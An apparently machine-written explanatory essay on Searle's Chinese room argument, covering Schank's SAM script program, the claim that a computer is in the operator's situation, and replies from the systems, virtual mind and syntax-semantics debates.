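# Whether a computer is in the same situation as the Chinese room operator with respect to understanding

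## What the operator does and what he is compared with

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about whether a computer can understand language, published by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, he follows the rules, and he passes back Chinese answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program understands none either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his reason, from a 1999 summary: "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have."

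The man in the room is the *operator*. The *sameness claim* is that a computer running a program has nothing relevant to understanding that the operator lacks. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what the operator does and which part of a computer he resembles when doing it.

### Schank's story programs

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues were writing at Yale in the 1970s to simulate the way people understand stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) illustrated their work with a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. The hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and the man storms out without paying or tipping. Any reader asked whether he ate it will answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail. In a second version, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip, and the reader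 will answer yes.

People can do this because they know how restaurants work. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed writing that knowledge down as a *script*, a stock sequence of events for a familiar situation. The restaurant script covers, in order, arriving, sitting down, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Each stage consists of smaller acts. In the eating scene of the version that Bower, Black and Turner (1979) printed, the cook gives the food to the waitress, the waitress brings it to the customer and the customer eats it.

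The Yale program that used these scripts was SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975) explains how it answered questions. In one of her stories, John goes to a restaurant, gets a menu from the hostess, orders lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. SAM answered the question "What did John eat?" with "Lobster", though there is no mention of eating in the story. The program had matched the sentences to events in the script and filled in the events that normally come between them, so its stored version of the story included the meal.

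Some answers required additional mechanisms. SAM could have answered "Did the waiter give John a menu?" with just "No". But in the script the customer always gets a menu, while the person who hands it over can vary, so SAM treated the question as being about who gave the menu and printed "No, the hostess gave John a menu." For why-questions, it used a small hierarchy of goals in which getting a menu comes before ordering. When asked why the hostess gave John a menu, it therefore answered "So John could order." The group also had SAM paraphrase a lobster story of this kind in Chinese, years before Searle proposed the Chinese room.

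The burnt hamburger story also has a counterpart in a real SAM session, reproduced in the course slides *Understanding Connected Text*. John asks for a hot dog, learns that there are none, asks for a hamburger instead, gets it burnt and leaves. SAM output that John did not pay the check, because the overdone hamburger made him angry and he left.

Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, described the Yale group's program SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand." In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, they admitted that nobody could put in a script for every possible story, and that people must have more general ways of planning to fall back on. But they were content to use the word "understanding" for the few situations SAM could handle.

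### Strong and weak AI

Searle wanted to know whether people who said that programs "understand" meant the word literally. He distinguished two views of what such programs achieve. According to *weak AI*, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. Searle did not object to this view. According to *strong AI*, a suitably programmed computer literally understands because of its program, and the program also explains how human beings understand.

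In a footnote, Searle declined to attribute these claims to Schank himself, which seems fair. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) complained that psychologists had not taken seriously the idea that a computer program could embody a theory, and he wanted his representations of meaning to be as psychologically correct as he could make them. Someone could share this ambition to explain people and still doubt that the machine understands anything.

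Searle granted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories in English, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. He thought that his car and his adding machine understood nothing, and that we only talk as if they did, as when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He claimed that Schank's computer also has no understanding in the literal sense, so even a little understanding, like his of German, would refute him.

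### The thought experiment of 1980

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes, so he imagined doing the computer's job himself. Most people know the short version of this thought experiment, with one rulebook and some boxes of symbols. The original is more elaborate because it copies the parts of Schank's program.

The operator begins with a large batch of Chinese writing. He can't read it, and he isn't confident that he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then gets a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. He fully understands the rules, which identify the Chinese characters only by their shapes. Finally, he gets a third batch, with more English rules for connecting it with the first two and for choosing which shapes to hand back in response to the shapes he receives.

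Unknown to the operator, the people outside call the first batch a "script", in Schank's sense, the second a "story", and the third "questions". They call the characters he sends back "answers to the questions" and the English rules "the program".

Suppose the story is the one about the burnt hamburger. The first batch contains the restaurant script in Chinese, the second contains the story of the angry customer, and the third contains a question about whether he ate. The operator compares the shapes of the characters, follows a long series of instructions, copies out a character or two and passes the paper outside, where a Chinese reader sees a correct "no". The operator doesn't know that the story involved a hamburger or that he was asked a question.

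Searle next supposes that the programmers get so good at writing rules, and the operator so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle deliberately goes far beyond SAM, which could handle a few stock situations but not ordinary conversation. He wrote that nothing in the argument depends on the details of Schank's programs, and he meant it to cover any simulation of human mental phenomena on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Pointing out that the programs of the 1970s were crude, or that later ones are better, therefore doesn't answer his argument.

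In the last part of the set-up, which retellings often omit, the people outside also send in stories and questions in English, and the operator answers these without using the rulebook. Judged from outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good, but he knows what the English sentences mean and is only matching shapes in the Chinese. Searle can therefore compare the Chinese case with real understanding in the same man.

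### The computing terms and the meaning terms

A *program* is a set of instructions, and in the room it is the English rulebook. The *processor* is the part of a computer that carries out the instructions, and the operator is usually compared to it. *Memory* holds the program, the data and intermediate results. Searle gives the operator a ledger of rules, a stock of Chinese symbols and plenty of scratch paper, which together serve as memory.

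An *implementation* (Searle's word is "instantiation") is the physical running of a program, by a machine or by a person with paper. A rulebook on a shelf is a program that nobody is implementing. Once the operator starts following it, his work is one implementation, and a computer running the same program would be another. Implementations can use odd materials. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

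*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form alone. When Searle calls the operator's symbols "formal", he means that the man can identify them entirely by shape. *Semantics* is what symbols mean or refer to. The operator learns from his instructions which squiggles go with which, but not that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers.

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, which has no special connection to intending. A belief that it is raining has intentionality, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular does not. Searle later stated his conclusion in terms of intentionality and consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his 1980 argument, which concerned understanding, does not directly support that shift. Someone might hold that a running program can understand Chinese without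 being conscious.

### Turing's paper machine

The idea of a person running a program is older than Searle's Chinese room. In a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", the British mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a series of simple steps like a computer program but written in ordinary English for a person to carry out. He had written one for chess. No electronic computer of the time could execute it, so Turing carried out the steps himself with pencil and paper, taking more than half an hour over each move. He beat a beginner and lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie.

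Turing knew how to play chess, but the procedure doesn't require that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the case into one similar to the Chinese room. Someone who has never heard of chess sits in a closed room, follows the instruction book, and slips a piece of paper marked "N-KB3" under the door. The people outside recognize what is to him just a string of marks as a knight move, and they reply with a move of their own. If they watched only the board, they might well think a strong player was in the room.

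Most people will want to say that the person in the room still does not know how to play chess. The answer is less obvious for the person, the manuals and the paper taken together, or for an electronic computer that runs the same instructions. One could hold that either of these plays chess, or that it merely simulates playing. The chess case feels less loaded than the Chinese one, perhaps because we are used to saying that computers play chess and rarely ask what they understand about it.

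### Which part of the computer?

When someone says that "the computer" understands, or that it doesn't, the phrase could refer to at least four different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of a 1978 paper by Schank attributes understanding to his group's computer, while the body of the paper attributes understanding of stories to the program, SAM. Searle was similarly loose when he wrote that in the Chinese case "the computer is me", since the room also contains the rulebook and the batches of symbols.

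| Candidate | Counterpart in the room | What "the computer does not understand Chinese" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The processor | The operator | The part that carries out the instructions understands no Chinese |
| The program | The English rulebook | The set of instructions understands no Chinese |
| The whole computer | Operator, rulebook, symbols and paper together | The complete machine, while running the program, understands no Chinese |
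| A mind the running program might create | Whoever is giving the Chinese answers, if anyone is | Running the program brings no mind that understands Chinese into existence |

A person can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. A firm believer in strong AI can agree that a processor doesn't understand Chinese, just as nobody expects an unopened rulebook to understand it. Denying that the whole running machine understands Chinese is a much stronger claim. Someone who makes that claim might still accept that the running program creates a mind, because the mind would be distinct from the machine, as a character in a video game is distinct from the console.

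Searle holds that a computer, under any of these descriptions, is in the same situation as the operator with respect to understanding, and he concludes from this that it does not understand Chinese. The *systems reply* is that the operator is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The *virtual mind reply* is that running the program may create a mind distinct from both the operator and the physical system. Other critics think the operator is a poor match even for the processor, because a processor does not follow rules in the way that a man reading instructions does. Defenders of the *robot reply* accept Searle's conclusion about the room but hold that a computer could understand if sensors and limbs connected it causally to the world. Another reply uses *externalism*, the view that what a state means depends partly on its causal relations to things outside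 the system, to argue that humans differ from computers because humans' causal relations to the world are open to change. Some critics also suspect that the comparison would rule out understanding in brains, since a single neuron understands no more Chinese than the operator does, yet some brains understand it.

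## The case that a computer lacks what the operator lacks

Searle's inference from the operator to the computer is short enough to write out in full:

1. The operator runs a program that produces good Chinese answers.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
4. So the computer understands no Chinese by virtue of running the program.

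Line 3, the sameness claim, requires only that the operator have everything relevant that the computer has. He can also have things the computer lacks. He speaks English, has eaten hamburgers, and probably gets bored. These differences don't weaken Searle's argument. If the man has everything relevant that the computer has, and more, and still understands no Chinese, the case that the program produces understanding is even weaker. To reject line 3, a critic has to name something relevant that the computer has and the man lacks.

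### "For the same reasons" and "qua computer"

In 1980, Searle wrote that Schank's computer understands nothing of any stories "for the same reasons" that he understands nothing of the Chinese ones. In the room, Searle himself is the computer, so there is no separate machine to compare him with. Where the computer is a separate machine, it "has nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing." Taken at face value, this claim covers everything about the machine, including its wiring and what it is made of. Searle's conclusion is just as broad. He says the computer's understanding is zero.

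The 1999 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more careful. If the man does not understand Chinese on the basis of implementing the program, then no other digital computer does "solely on that basis", because no computer, "qua computer", has anything he lacks. "Qua" is Latin for "in the capacity of". A postman may speak Greek, but he doesn't speak it qua postman, because the job doesn't require it. A computer, qua computer, runs a program. Its weight, power supply and heat output are not features it has qua computer, because a different machine could run the same program without sharing any of them.

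"Solely on that basis" limits the conclusion in the same way. If computer chips gave off understanding as they give off heat, the computer would understand Chinese and the man would not. Searle's 1999 sentence would still be true, because the understanding would come from the chips and not the program. Searle accepted something close to this in 1990, when he conceded that there is no "logically compelling reason" why computers could not also give off consciousness (quoted in Hauser 1997, *Searle's Chinese Box*).

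With these restrictions, the sameness claim is very hard to deny, but it is also much weaker. A computer considered only as something that runs the program has just one relevant property, which the operator shares, so the claim is close to true by definition. The 1980 sentence is a substantial claim about real machines, and to know that it is true, we would have to know that nothing about the machine matters to understanding except that it runs the program.

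The narrow conclusion already appears in Searle's 1980 paper, alongside the broad one. Near the end, he asks whether something could understand "solely by virtue of" being a computer with the right program, and answers no. But he accepts that a machine can think, because we are machines, and that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated what matters about the nervous system. He even accepts that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because humans fit that description.

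Hauser thinks Searle moves without justification from the narrow conclusion to the broad one. He separates three claims: that some computers already think, that computers can or someday will think, and that thinking simply is running the right program. In his view, Searle's argument counts at most against the third. But Searle calls that claim "strong AI" and contrasts it with "weak AI", the view that computers only simulate thought. Readers who give up strong AI therefore feel they have to accept weak AI, and they overlook the possibility that a computer really thinks, though not just because of its program.

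Hauser seems to be right about this. The numbered inference shows, at most, that the program is not what would make a computer understand. To conclude that the computer understands nothing, Searle needs to add the premise that it has no other source of understanding. That premise is easy to grant for Schank's machine, since nobody had suggested another source.

### Why strong AI invites the test

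Searle argues that supporters of strong AI are committed to treating the man in the room as a fair test of whether a machine understands.

A program is the same program whatever carries out its steps. Searle thought this was a large part of strong AI's appeal. If the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, researchers can study the mind without waiting for neuroscience. But if the program alone is enough for understanding, whoever runs it should understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives any system running it an understanding of Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false.

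This version doesn't use the sameness claim. If a drug is claimed to cure everyone who takes it, one patient who takes it and stays ill refutes the claim. His case doesn't show that the drug cures nobody, because other patients may have an enzyme he lacks. To extend the result to them, you would have to know that they have nothing relevant that he lacks. Extending the result from the operator to computers likewise requires the sameness claim, which is that computers have nothing relevant to understanding that the operator lacks.

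A supporter of strong AI could say that the program produces understanding only when a suitable machine runs it. This view is coherent, but it gives up the idea that the program is enough for understanding. Searle also points out that whatever physical property the supporter picks, the same program could run on something without it, such as a system of water pipes. The property would therefore belong to the machine and not to the program.

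The man is also a favorable test case for the view that following a program can produce understanding, because he has a working brain and already understands a language. Pipes and pebbles might fail to understand because they lack some basic ingredient of a mind. If following a program could produce understanding in anything, we should expect it to do so in the man, and Searle argues that the program adds nothing to his ability to understand Chinese. The argument also doesn't require anyone to build the room. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle told his early critics that the possibility is enough. If someone could run the program and still lack the right kind of intentionality, then running the program cannot be what intentionality consists in.

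The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended this reasoning in 1989. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he took the question to be whether a program that simulates understanding can be said to understand. He wrote that Searle's argument looks valid "on the face of it" and that it certainly works against the systems reply, the most common objection. Asking about the program helps Searle, because the program is what the man and the computer share. Critics have more room to object if the question is about the whole machine. Harnad believed that symbols need a connection to the world through the senses and movement, so his defence is limited to programs that only handle symbols.

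### The argument from syntax and semantics

The thought experiment presents a man who fails to understand Chinese, but it doesn't explain the failure. In his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle gave an explanation in the form of a short argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out roughly as follows:

- Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
- Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
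- Syntax by itself does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
- Therefore, programs by themselves do not amount to minds and are not enough to produce them.

If the argument works, it supports the claim that a computer is in the same situation as the operator, and Searle is no longer generalizing from a single man. The operator fails to understand because his rules deal only with shapes, and as far as the program goes, a computer has the same rules.

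The premise about syntax is the most disputed, but an example from logic makes it plausible. A logician setting up a formal language first lists the symbols and gives rules for manipulating strings of them. The strings mean nothing until the logician adds an interpretation, and the logician could add a different one without changing the rules.

Hauser doubts that the conclusion follows. On the plainest reading, the premises are that every program is formal, that every mind has semantics, and that some formal things, such as the uninterpreted strings in a logic class, lack semantics. Every program might still have semantics and be a mind, since the premises don't establish that programs are among the formal things that lack semantics.

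To close the gap, Searle needs the stronger premise that no purely formal property guarantees semantics. Hauser accepts that this premise makes the argument valid, but he denies that the relevant property of programs is purely formal. Only a running program is a candidate for thinking, yet a copy stored on a diskette has exactly the same syntax. The difference is that running a program is a physical process that happens over time.

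The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. It argues that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake, which is clearly wrong. Searle could reply that a recipe requires flour and butter, whereas a program doesn't require any particular material, which was supposed to be the attraction of strong AI.

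These objections damage the 1984 argument more than the thought experiment. The operator is running a program, not just holding a copy of it, and Searle says that he still doesn't understand.

It is also unclear which of the two arguments is meant to support the other. The usual view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the thought experiment supports the premise about syntax. But Hauser notes that by 1992 Searle was saying the reverse, that the experiment rests on the "simple logical truth" that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. If each supports the other, neither has independent support. Hauser finds it odd that Searle did not argue directly from the experiment: running the program does not give the man semantics, minds have semantics, so running the program is not enough for a mind. Hauser agrees that this argument is valid but does not accept its premise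 about the man.

### Meaning from relations among symbols

Rapaport (1988), a philosopher and AI researcher, rejects the premise about syntax in *To Think or Not to Think*, a review of Searle's 1984 book. Searle regards the premise as a logical truth, but Rapaport thinks it is factually false.

Whether a computer lacks semantics depends on what "semantics" means. Rapaport says that a system has external semantics if it can associate its symbols with objects in the world, and internal semantics if it can associate them with other symbols inside it. He doubts that people ever associate symbols with objects directly. When someone sees a hamburger, the hamburger causes an internal representation, and the person links the word "hamburger" to that representation. On this view, our own semantics connects one network of internal symbols, the words, to another that comes from the senses. Programs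 can also connect symbols to symbols, and Rapaport holds that such connections are all that understanding requires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this type of theory. A state of a computer might represent kiwis because it is connected to the states for "bird" and "flightless". The state for "flightless" might get its content by negating a representation of being able to fly.

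Rapaport takes up Searle's claim that a calculator adding 6 and 3 doesn't know that the numeral "6" stands for the number six. He asks how we know what "6" stands for, and suggests that we know it by having a network of arithmetical concepts. A computer could have the same network. We could not force it to interpret the symbols as we do, but two people's concepts of six don't have to match either.

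The number six is Rapaport's best case, because there is arguably little to know about it beyond how it relates to other numbers. Hamburgers are a harder case, because someone could learn every connection between the Chinese words for hamburger, bread and beef without finding out that any of them is a word for food. Rapaport can reply that the full network includes representations from the senses. But Schank's programs had no senses, so on Rapaport's account SAM probably would not know much about hamburgers.

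Rapaport also objects to how Searle compares the operator's Chinese with his English. The man looks up explicit rules to answer in Chinese, but he simply answers in English. Rapaport says a fair comparison would use an English room, with a rulebook for English. In his view, English speakers don't need the book because they have internalized their procedure, or "compiled" it, as programmers say. If Rapaport is right, the man could also be handling symbols by rules when he uses English, without noticing.

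In 1980 Searle considered the possibility that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation. He admitted that he had not shown this to be false, but he found it incredible and saw no reason to believe it. The admission matters because the contrast between the two languages shows only that the man's Chinese lacks something that his English has. It does not show whether the missing thing is something other than symbols or just more symbols with better connections.

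Even so, Rapaport does not think the operator understands Chinese. The rulebook connects the Chinese symbols to one another, but nothing connects them to the operator's own idea of a hamburger. Rapaport attributes the understanding to the operator, the rules and the stored data together, which is a version of the systems reply.

### Whether the operator runs the program

The inference also depends on the claims that the operator runs the program and that he understands no Chinese, both of which Hauser disputes.

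He argues that following such a complicated program by hand is probably beyond human ability. With pencil and paper, the operator would be too slow to hold a conversation, or even to answer letters at a normal pace. The operator would therefore fail the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. If he memorized the rules instead, he would be faster but less accurate, and one slip could make everything after it nonsense.

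According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Maudlin concluded that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking. The encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages.

Disqualifying the operator for being slow is also awkward for many believers in strong AI, because a common argument for thinking machines ignores speed. As Hauser describes it, the argument is that thinking is a kind of computation, a universal Turing machine can compute anything computable, and digital computers are, practical limits aside, universal Turing machines, so digital computers can think. Hauser says that we have to abandon this argument once we treat timing as essential. He is happy to do so, because he bases his own belief in thinking computers on what they visibly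 do.

### Whether he understands nothing

Searle's evidence that the operator doesn't understand Chinese is that, when he imagines himself in the room, it seems obvious to him that he would not understand a word. In a 2002 paper summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hauser called this a Cartesian bias. Descartes could clearly imagine himself existing without his body, and he wrongly inferred that he could exist without it. Searle similarly infers that he would understand nothing because it would seem to him that he understood nothing. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but there might be exceptions, and the operator's situation is hardly normal. Hauser had argued in 1997 that it is unclear what the superhuman feat of running the program by hand would do to the operator's conscious mind.

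But Searle doesn't have to rely on introspection alone, because other people could check the operator's ignorance by asking him in English what the story was about or by handing him a Chinese menu. Anyone who maintains that he understands Chinese unconsciously has to accept that he cannot translate, explain or use a single word of it for his own purposes. The only evidence in favour would be the good answers he produces by following the rulebook, and those are no more evidence that he understands than that he and the rulebook together do. The claim that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese looks secure, and defenders of the systems reply and the virtual mind reply accept it.

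### Disputes over the word "understand"

Some of the disagreement comes from people using the word "understand" differently. In his 1978 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Schank said that SAM understands a story if it can create "a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" representing what happened. By that standard, SAM did understand the lobster story.

However, this definition doesn't distinguish the computer from the operator. If the operator ran SAM by hand, he would write the same chain on his scratch paper, in symbols he could not read. Either both he and the computer create the chain, and so understand in Schank's sense, or neither does. The definition also leaves out whether anyone knows what a lobster is. Schank himself later moved closer to Searle, and by 2015 he held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something."

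The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 1997 that Searle was only exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use unless certain stereotypical conditions hold. He thought nothing of scientific importance was at stake. He may be right that the conditions for using the word are fuzzy, but there is a real difference between a man who can order from the menu and one who can't, whatever we call it.

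In his 1980 paper, Searle attributed to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell the claim that computers understand in exactly the same sense as people. Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt replied to Searle in 2002 with "A Chinese Room that Understands", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two theses. Logical strong AI is the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands, and they agree that Searle refuted it. Empirical strong AI is the thesis that it is possible to program a computer to convincingly satisfy the ordinary criteria of understanding. They think Searle's argument does not refute this thesis, and that nobody can settle it without a definition of understanding that provides a test.

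Simon and Eisenstadt's own test concerns *intensions*. A word's intension is, roughly, the condition something must meet for the word to apply to it. Someone who has the right intension for "hamburger" can pick out the hamburgers. Simon and Eisenstadt discuss three actual programs and argue that computers can learn intensions by associating words with things they detect through sensory input. They add that it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can look inside the machine and see how it works. They find the evidence for empirical strong AI overwhelming.

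They compare the Chinese room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from his trainer. They think close observation would expose the operator, as it did the horse. The encyclopedia notes that they don't explain how, though testing the operator with the lunch menu would probably work.

Simon and Eisenstadt concede a good deal to Searle, because if passing the Turing test by running a program does not guarantee understanding, the general claim he set out to refute is false. Their positive evidence comes from programs with sensory input, whereas the operator in the original room gets only Chinese writing. The machine they defend therefore has an advantage over the operator, and Searle would ask whether that advantage matters.

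Searle had already answered demands for a definition of understanding in 1980. Critics told him that understanding comes in degrees, that there is sometimes no plain yes or no about whether someone understands something, and that in many cases we have to decide how to use the word. Searle replied, "Of course, of course," but he thought none of this mattered, because there are also clear cases where the word applies and clear cases where it doesn't. Similarly, borderline cases of baldness don't cast doubt on who has a full head of hair. The operator clearly understands no Chinese, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that whoever runs the program understands.

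Searle's other examples of zero understanding, such as his adding machine, are less secure. We can ask the operator what the story was about, and he will say he has no idea, but we have no comparable way to find out that an adding machine understands nothing. Searle also dismissed the computer scientist John McCarthy's suggestion that thermostats have beliefs. He openly gave no argument against it, saying only that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't. Hauser disagrees even about pocket calculators. He thinks they really do calculate that 7 + 5 is 12, and he counts calculating as a mental property, though few people will agree with him.

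## The view that the operator is only one part of the system

Many of Searle's critics accept that the operator understands no Chinese but deny that we can conclude anything about the computer from this. Defenders of the systems reply argue that he does only the work of a processor, and that the whole system understands, including the rulebook, the symbols and the scratch paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey wrote in 1986 that the person in the room is just the system's central processing unit.

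For defenders of the systems reply, whether a computer is in the same situation as the Chinese room operator depends on what "a computer" means. If it means the processor, they can accept the claim, since they expect the processor to understand no more Chinese than the man does. If it means the whole machine, they reject the claim, because the man corresponds to only one part of that machine.

### From the operator to the whole

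The philosopher Copeland (1993) argues in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that Searle's original argument is invalid, whether or not computers can understand. Searle moves from the premise that no amount of symbol handling enables the man to understand Chinese to the conclusion that no amount of symbol handling by the man enables the system to understand Chinese. Copeland compares this to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner has never done so.

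In a 2002 paper, Copeland used the example of a clerk who has no taxable assets in Japan but whose employer might. Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects that a company is nothing like the Chinese room, because it is a legal creation that can own things on behalf of people. But Copeland doesn't need the two to be alike, because a single case where the premise is true and the conclusion false shows that a form of argument is invalid. If Searle has some further reason for thinking that understanding, unlike taxable assets, can't belong to the whole if the man lacks it, he has to add that reason to the argument.

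Copeland also distinguishes his point from the systems reply. Defenders of that reply say that the system understands Chinese, and he agrees with Searle that they have merely assumed this. He says only that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands. Damper thinks there is little difference between the two positions, because one can read the systems reply as suggesting that the system might understand. But some of its defenders clearly meant more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that a system that seems able to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese."

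### Memorising the rulebook

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man internalizes the whole system. The operator memorizes the rulebook and the stored symbols, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room to work outdoors. When someone hands him a question about the burnt hamburger, he works through the rules and writes the right characters, but he still doesn't know that the story is about food. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because "there isn't anything in the system which isn't in him."

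Searle's reply that the operator could memorise the rules is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that keeping them on paper made the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with a later example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man called Otto has lost much of his memory and relies on notebooks. If Otto can keep an ability by moving information from his head into a notebook, Searle should be able to gain whatever abilities the room has by memorising its notebooks. An important difference is that Otto can read his notebook and uses it to run his own life, whereas the operator learns no more about hamburgers from memorising the rules than he did from reading them on paper.

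Some writers doubt that a man who had memorised so much would still not understand Chinese. Damper recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote and feeling that he understood multiplication better and better as he used them to solve problems. He takes the point from Robert Abelson, Schank's collaborator, who asked in 1980 when a person passes from merely manipulating rules to really understanding. Damper admits that a teacher helps the schoolchild to engage with the problem, while the operator doesn't know that he is answering questions.

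In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1*, Restrepo (2012) disputes the near-consensus among Searle's critics that the man's mental properties are irrelevant. In the second part of the paper, Restrepo puts the man through hypothetical psychological tests and strengthened Turing tests, and concludes that the man does understand Chinese.

The man Searle describes doesn't seem to understand Chinese. A child who has learned that six threes are eighteen can apply it by counting out sweets, but the operator might order food from a Chinese waiter without knowing he had done so. Most critics therefore look for something else in the situation that might understand the conversation.

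### Whether part of a man can do what he cannot

Copeland points out that the memorising variant is a new argument, with two premises that the original lacked. One is that the system is now part of the man. The other, which Copeland calls the Part-Of principle, is that if a man can't do something, no part of him can. These premises make the argument valid. But Searle doesn't defend the Part-Of principle, and it is false as a general rule, since a man's hand can fit into a shoebox even though the man can't.

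Copeland's own counterexample involves a mental ability. Copeland imagines AI researchers who kidnap a man, wire his head to a keyboard and a screen, and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without damaging his other faculties. The program is very good at proving theorems in tense logic, the branch of logic that deals with past and future, but the man can't understand the formulas on the screen. Part of him can therefore prove the theorems even though he can't.

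Searle could insist that the man can now prove theorems, since part of him can, and that the man is wrong when he says he can't. But Searle's argument depends on believing the operator when he says that he doesn't understand the symbols, and if the kidnapped man can be wrong about his own abilities, the operator can be too.

Copeland's 2002 paper, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a more everyday case. Modules in our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, yet few cricketers could solve a tensor equation themselves. Similarly, something inside the operator's head might understand Chinese although he does not. Searle could reply that nothing in a fielder's brain literally solves equations, and that scientists just describe it that way.

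Damper finds the kidnapping story wildly implausible and sympathises with Harnad, who dismisses such inventions as "heroics". That seems a little unfair, since the memorising operator is at least as fantastic. A better objection is that the kidnapped man's cortex sends its results directly to the screen, without his involvement, and Copeland himself says the principle fails where a part's output goes straight into the outside world. The operator, by contrast, deliberately carries out every step, so it is less natural to think of the Chinese system as a separate part of him that does its own work. But Searle's argument requires the principle to hold for the operator, and this difference doesn't establish that it does.

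### Two minds in one head

David Cole, in 1984, and Ned Block, in 1998, also rejected Searle's inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both held that a man who memorises the system doesn't become identical with it. The result would be more like multiple personality, with one person in the head who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese. The English speaker's ignorance of Chinese would then be no evidence about whether the Chinese speaker understands it.

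The blog post *Searle's Inside Man*, by zinbiel, illustrates this with a room that has separate slots for English and Chinese. Someone posts a Chinese story about burgers and then asks through the English slot, "Do you know what we've been discussing?" Without opening the rulebook, the operator answers that he has no idea. When the same question arrives in Chinese through the other slot, he follows the rules and sends back an answer saying that of course he knows. Searle's original experiment also included English questions, but the two slots make it easier to see that the operator's English answer doesn't depend on the rulebook.

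Searle anticipated the suggestion of two minds in 1980, when he considered a version of the systems reply in which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, that have little to do with each other. He replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem can tell that a story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle-squoggle" comes after "squiggle-squiggle". He added that the Chinese subsystem is really just a part of the English one, since it handles meaningless symbols according to rules in English.

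This description of the Chinese subsystem sounds a lot like a description of the operator. Searle says that "he" knows only that symbols come in at one end, that he manipulates them by rules written in English, and that other symbols go out. But the operator is the one who knows that the rules are in English. If there were a Chinese speaker in the same head, that person might know nothing about the rules, just as we know nothing about the firing of our own neurons. Searle may be right that there is no such person, but he hasn't shown it by listing what the operator knows.

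### Stomachs, hearts and livers

Searle also asked why anyone would believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem. The only reason he could find was that the man has the right input and output and a program that connects them. He thought this reason would apply far too widely. We can describe a stomach as processing information, and under some description it runs any number of programs. If input, output and a connecting program are enough for understanding, then stomachs, hearts and livers also understand.

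Searle thought it made no difference that the operator takes in information while the stomach takes in food. From the operator's point of view, the Chinese symbols contain no more information than food does. They count as information only because programmers and readers interpret them that way, and people could interpret food and its products the same way. He added that whether something has a mind can't be up to the observer. Otherwise anyone could classify people as mindless and hurricanes as thinking.

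The objection works against someone who holds that running any program is enough for understanding. It works less well against believers in strong AI, who attribute understanding only to things that run the right program. The stomach also can't answer questions the way the operator does. You could decide that your lunch means "Did the man eat the hamburger?" and that its remains mean "no", but you would have to invent a new code for every meal and supply all the answers yourself. The Chinese characters, by contrast, already have meanings for their readers, and the operator's replies keep making sense to people who don't know how he produces them.

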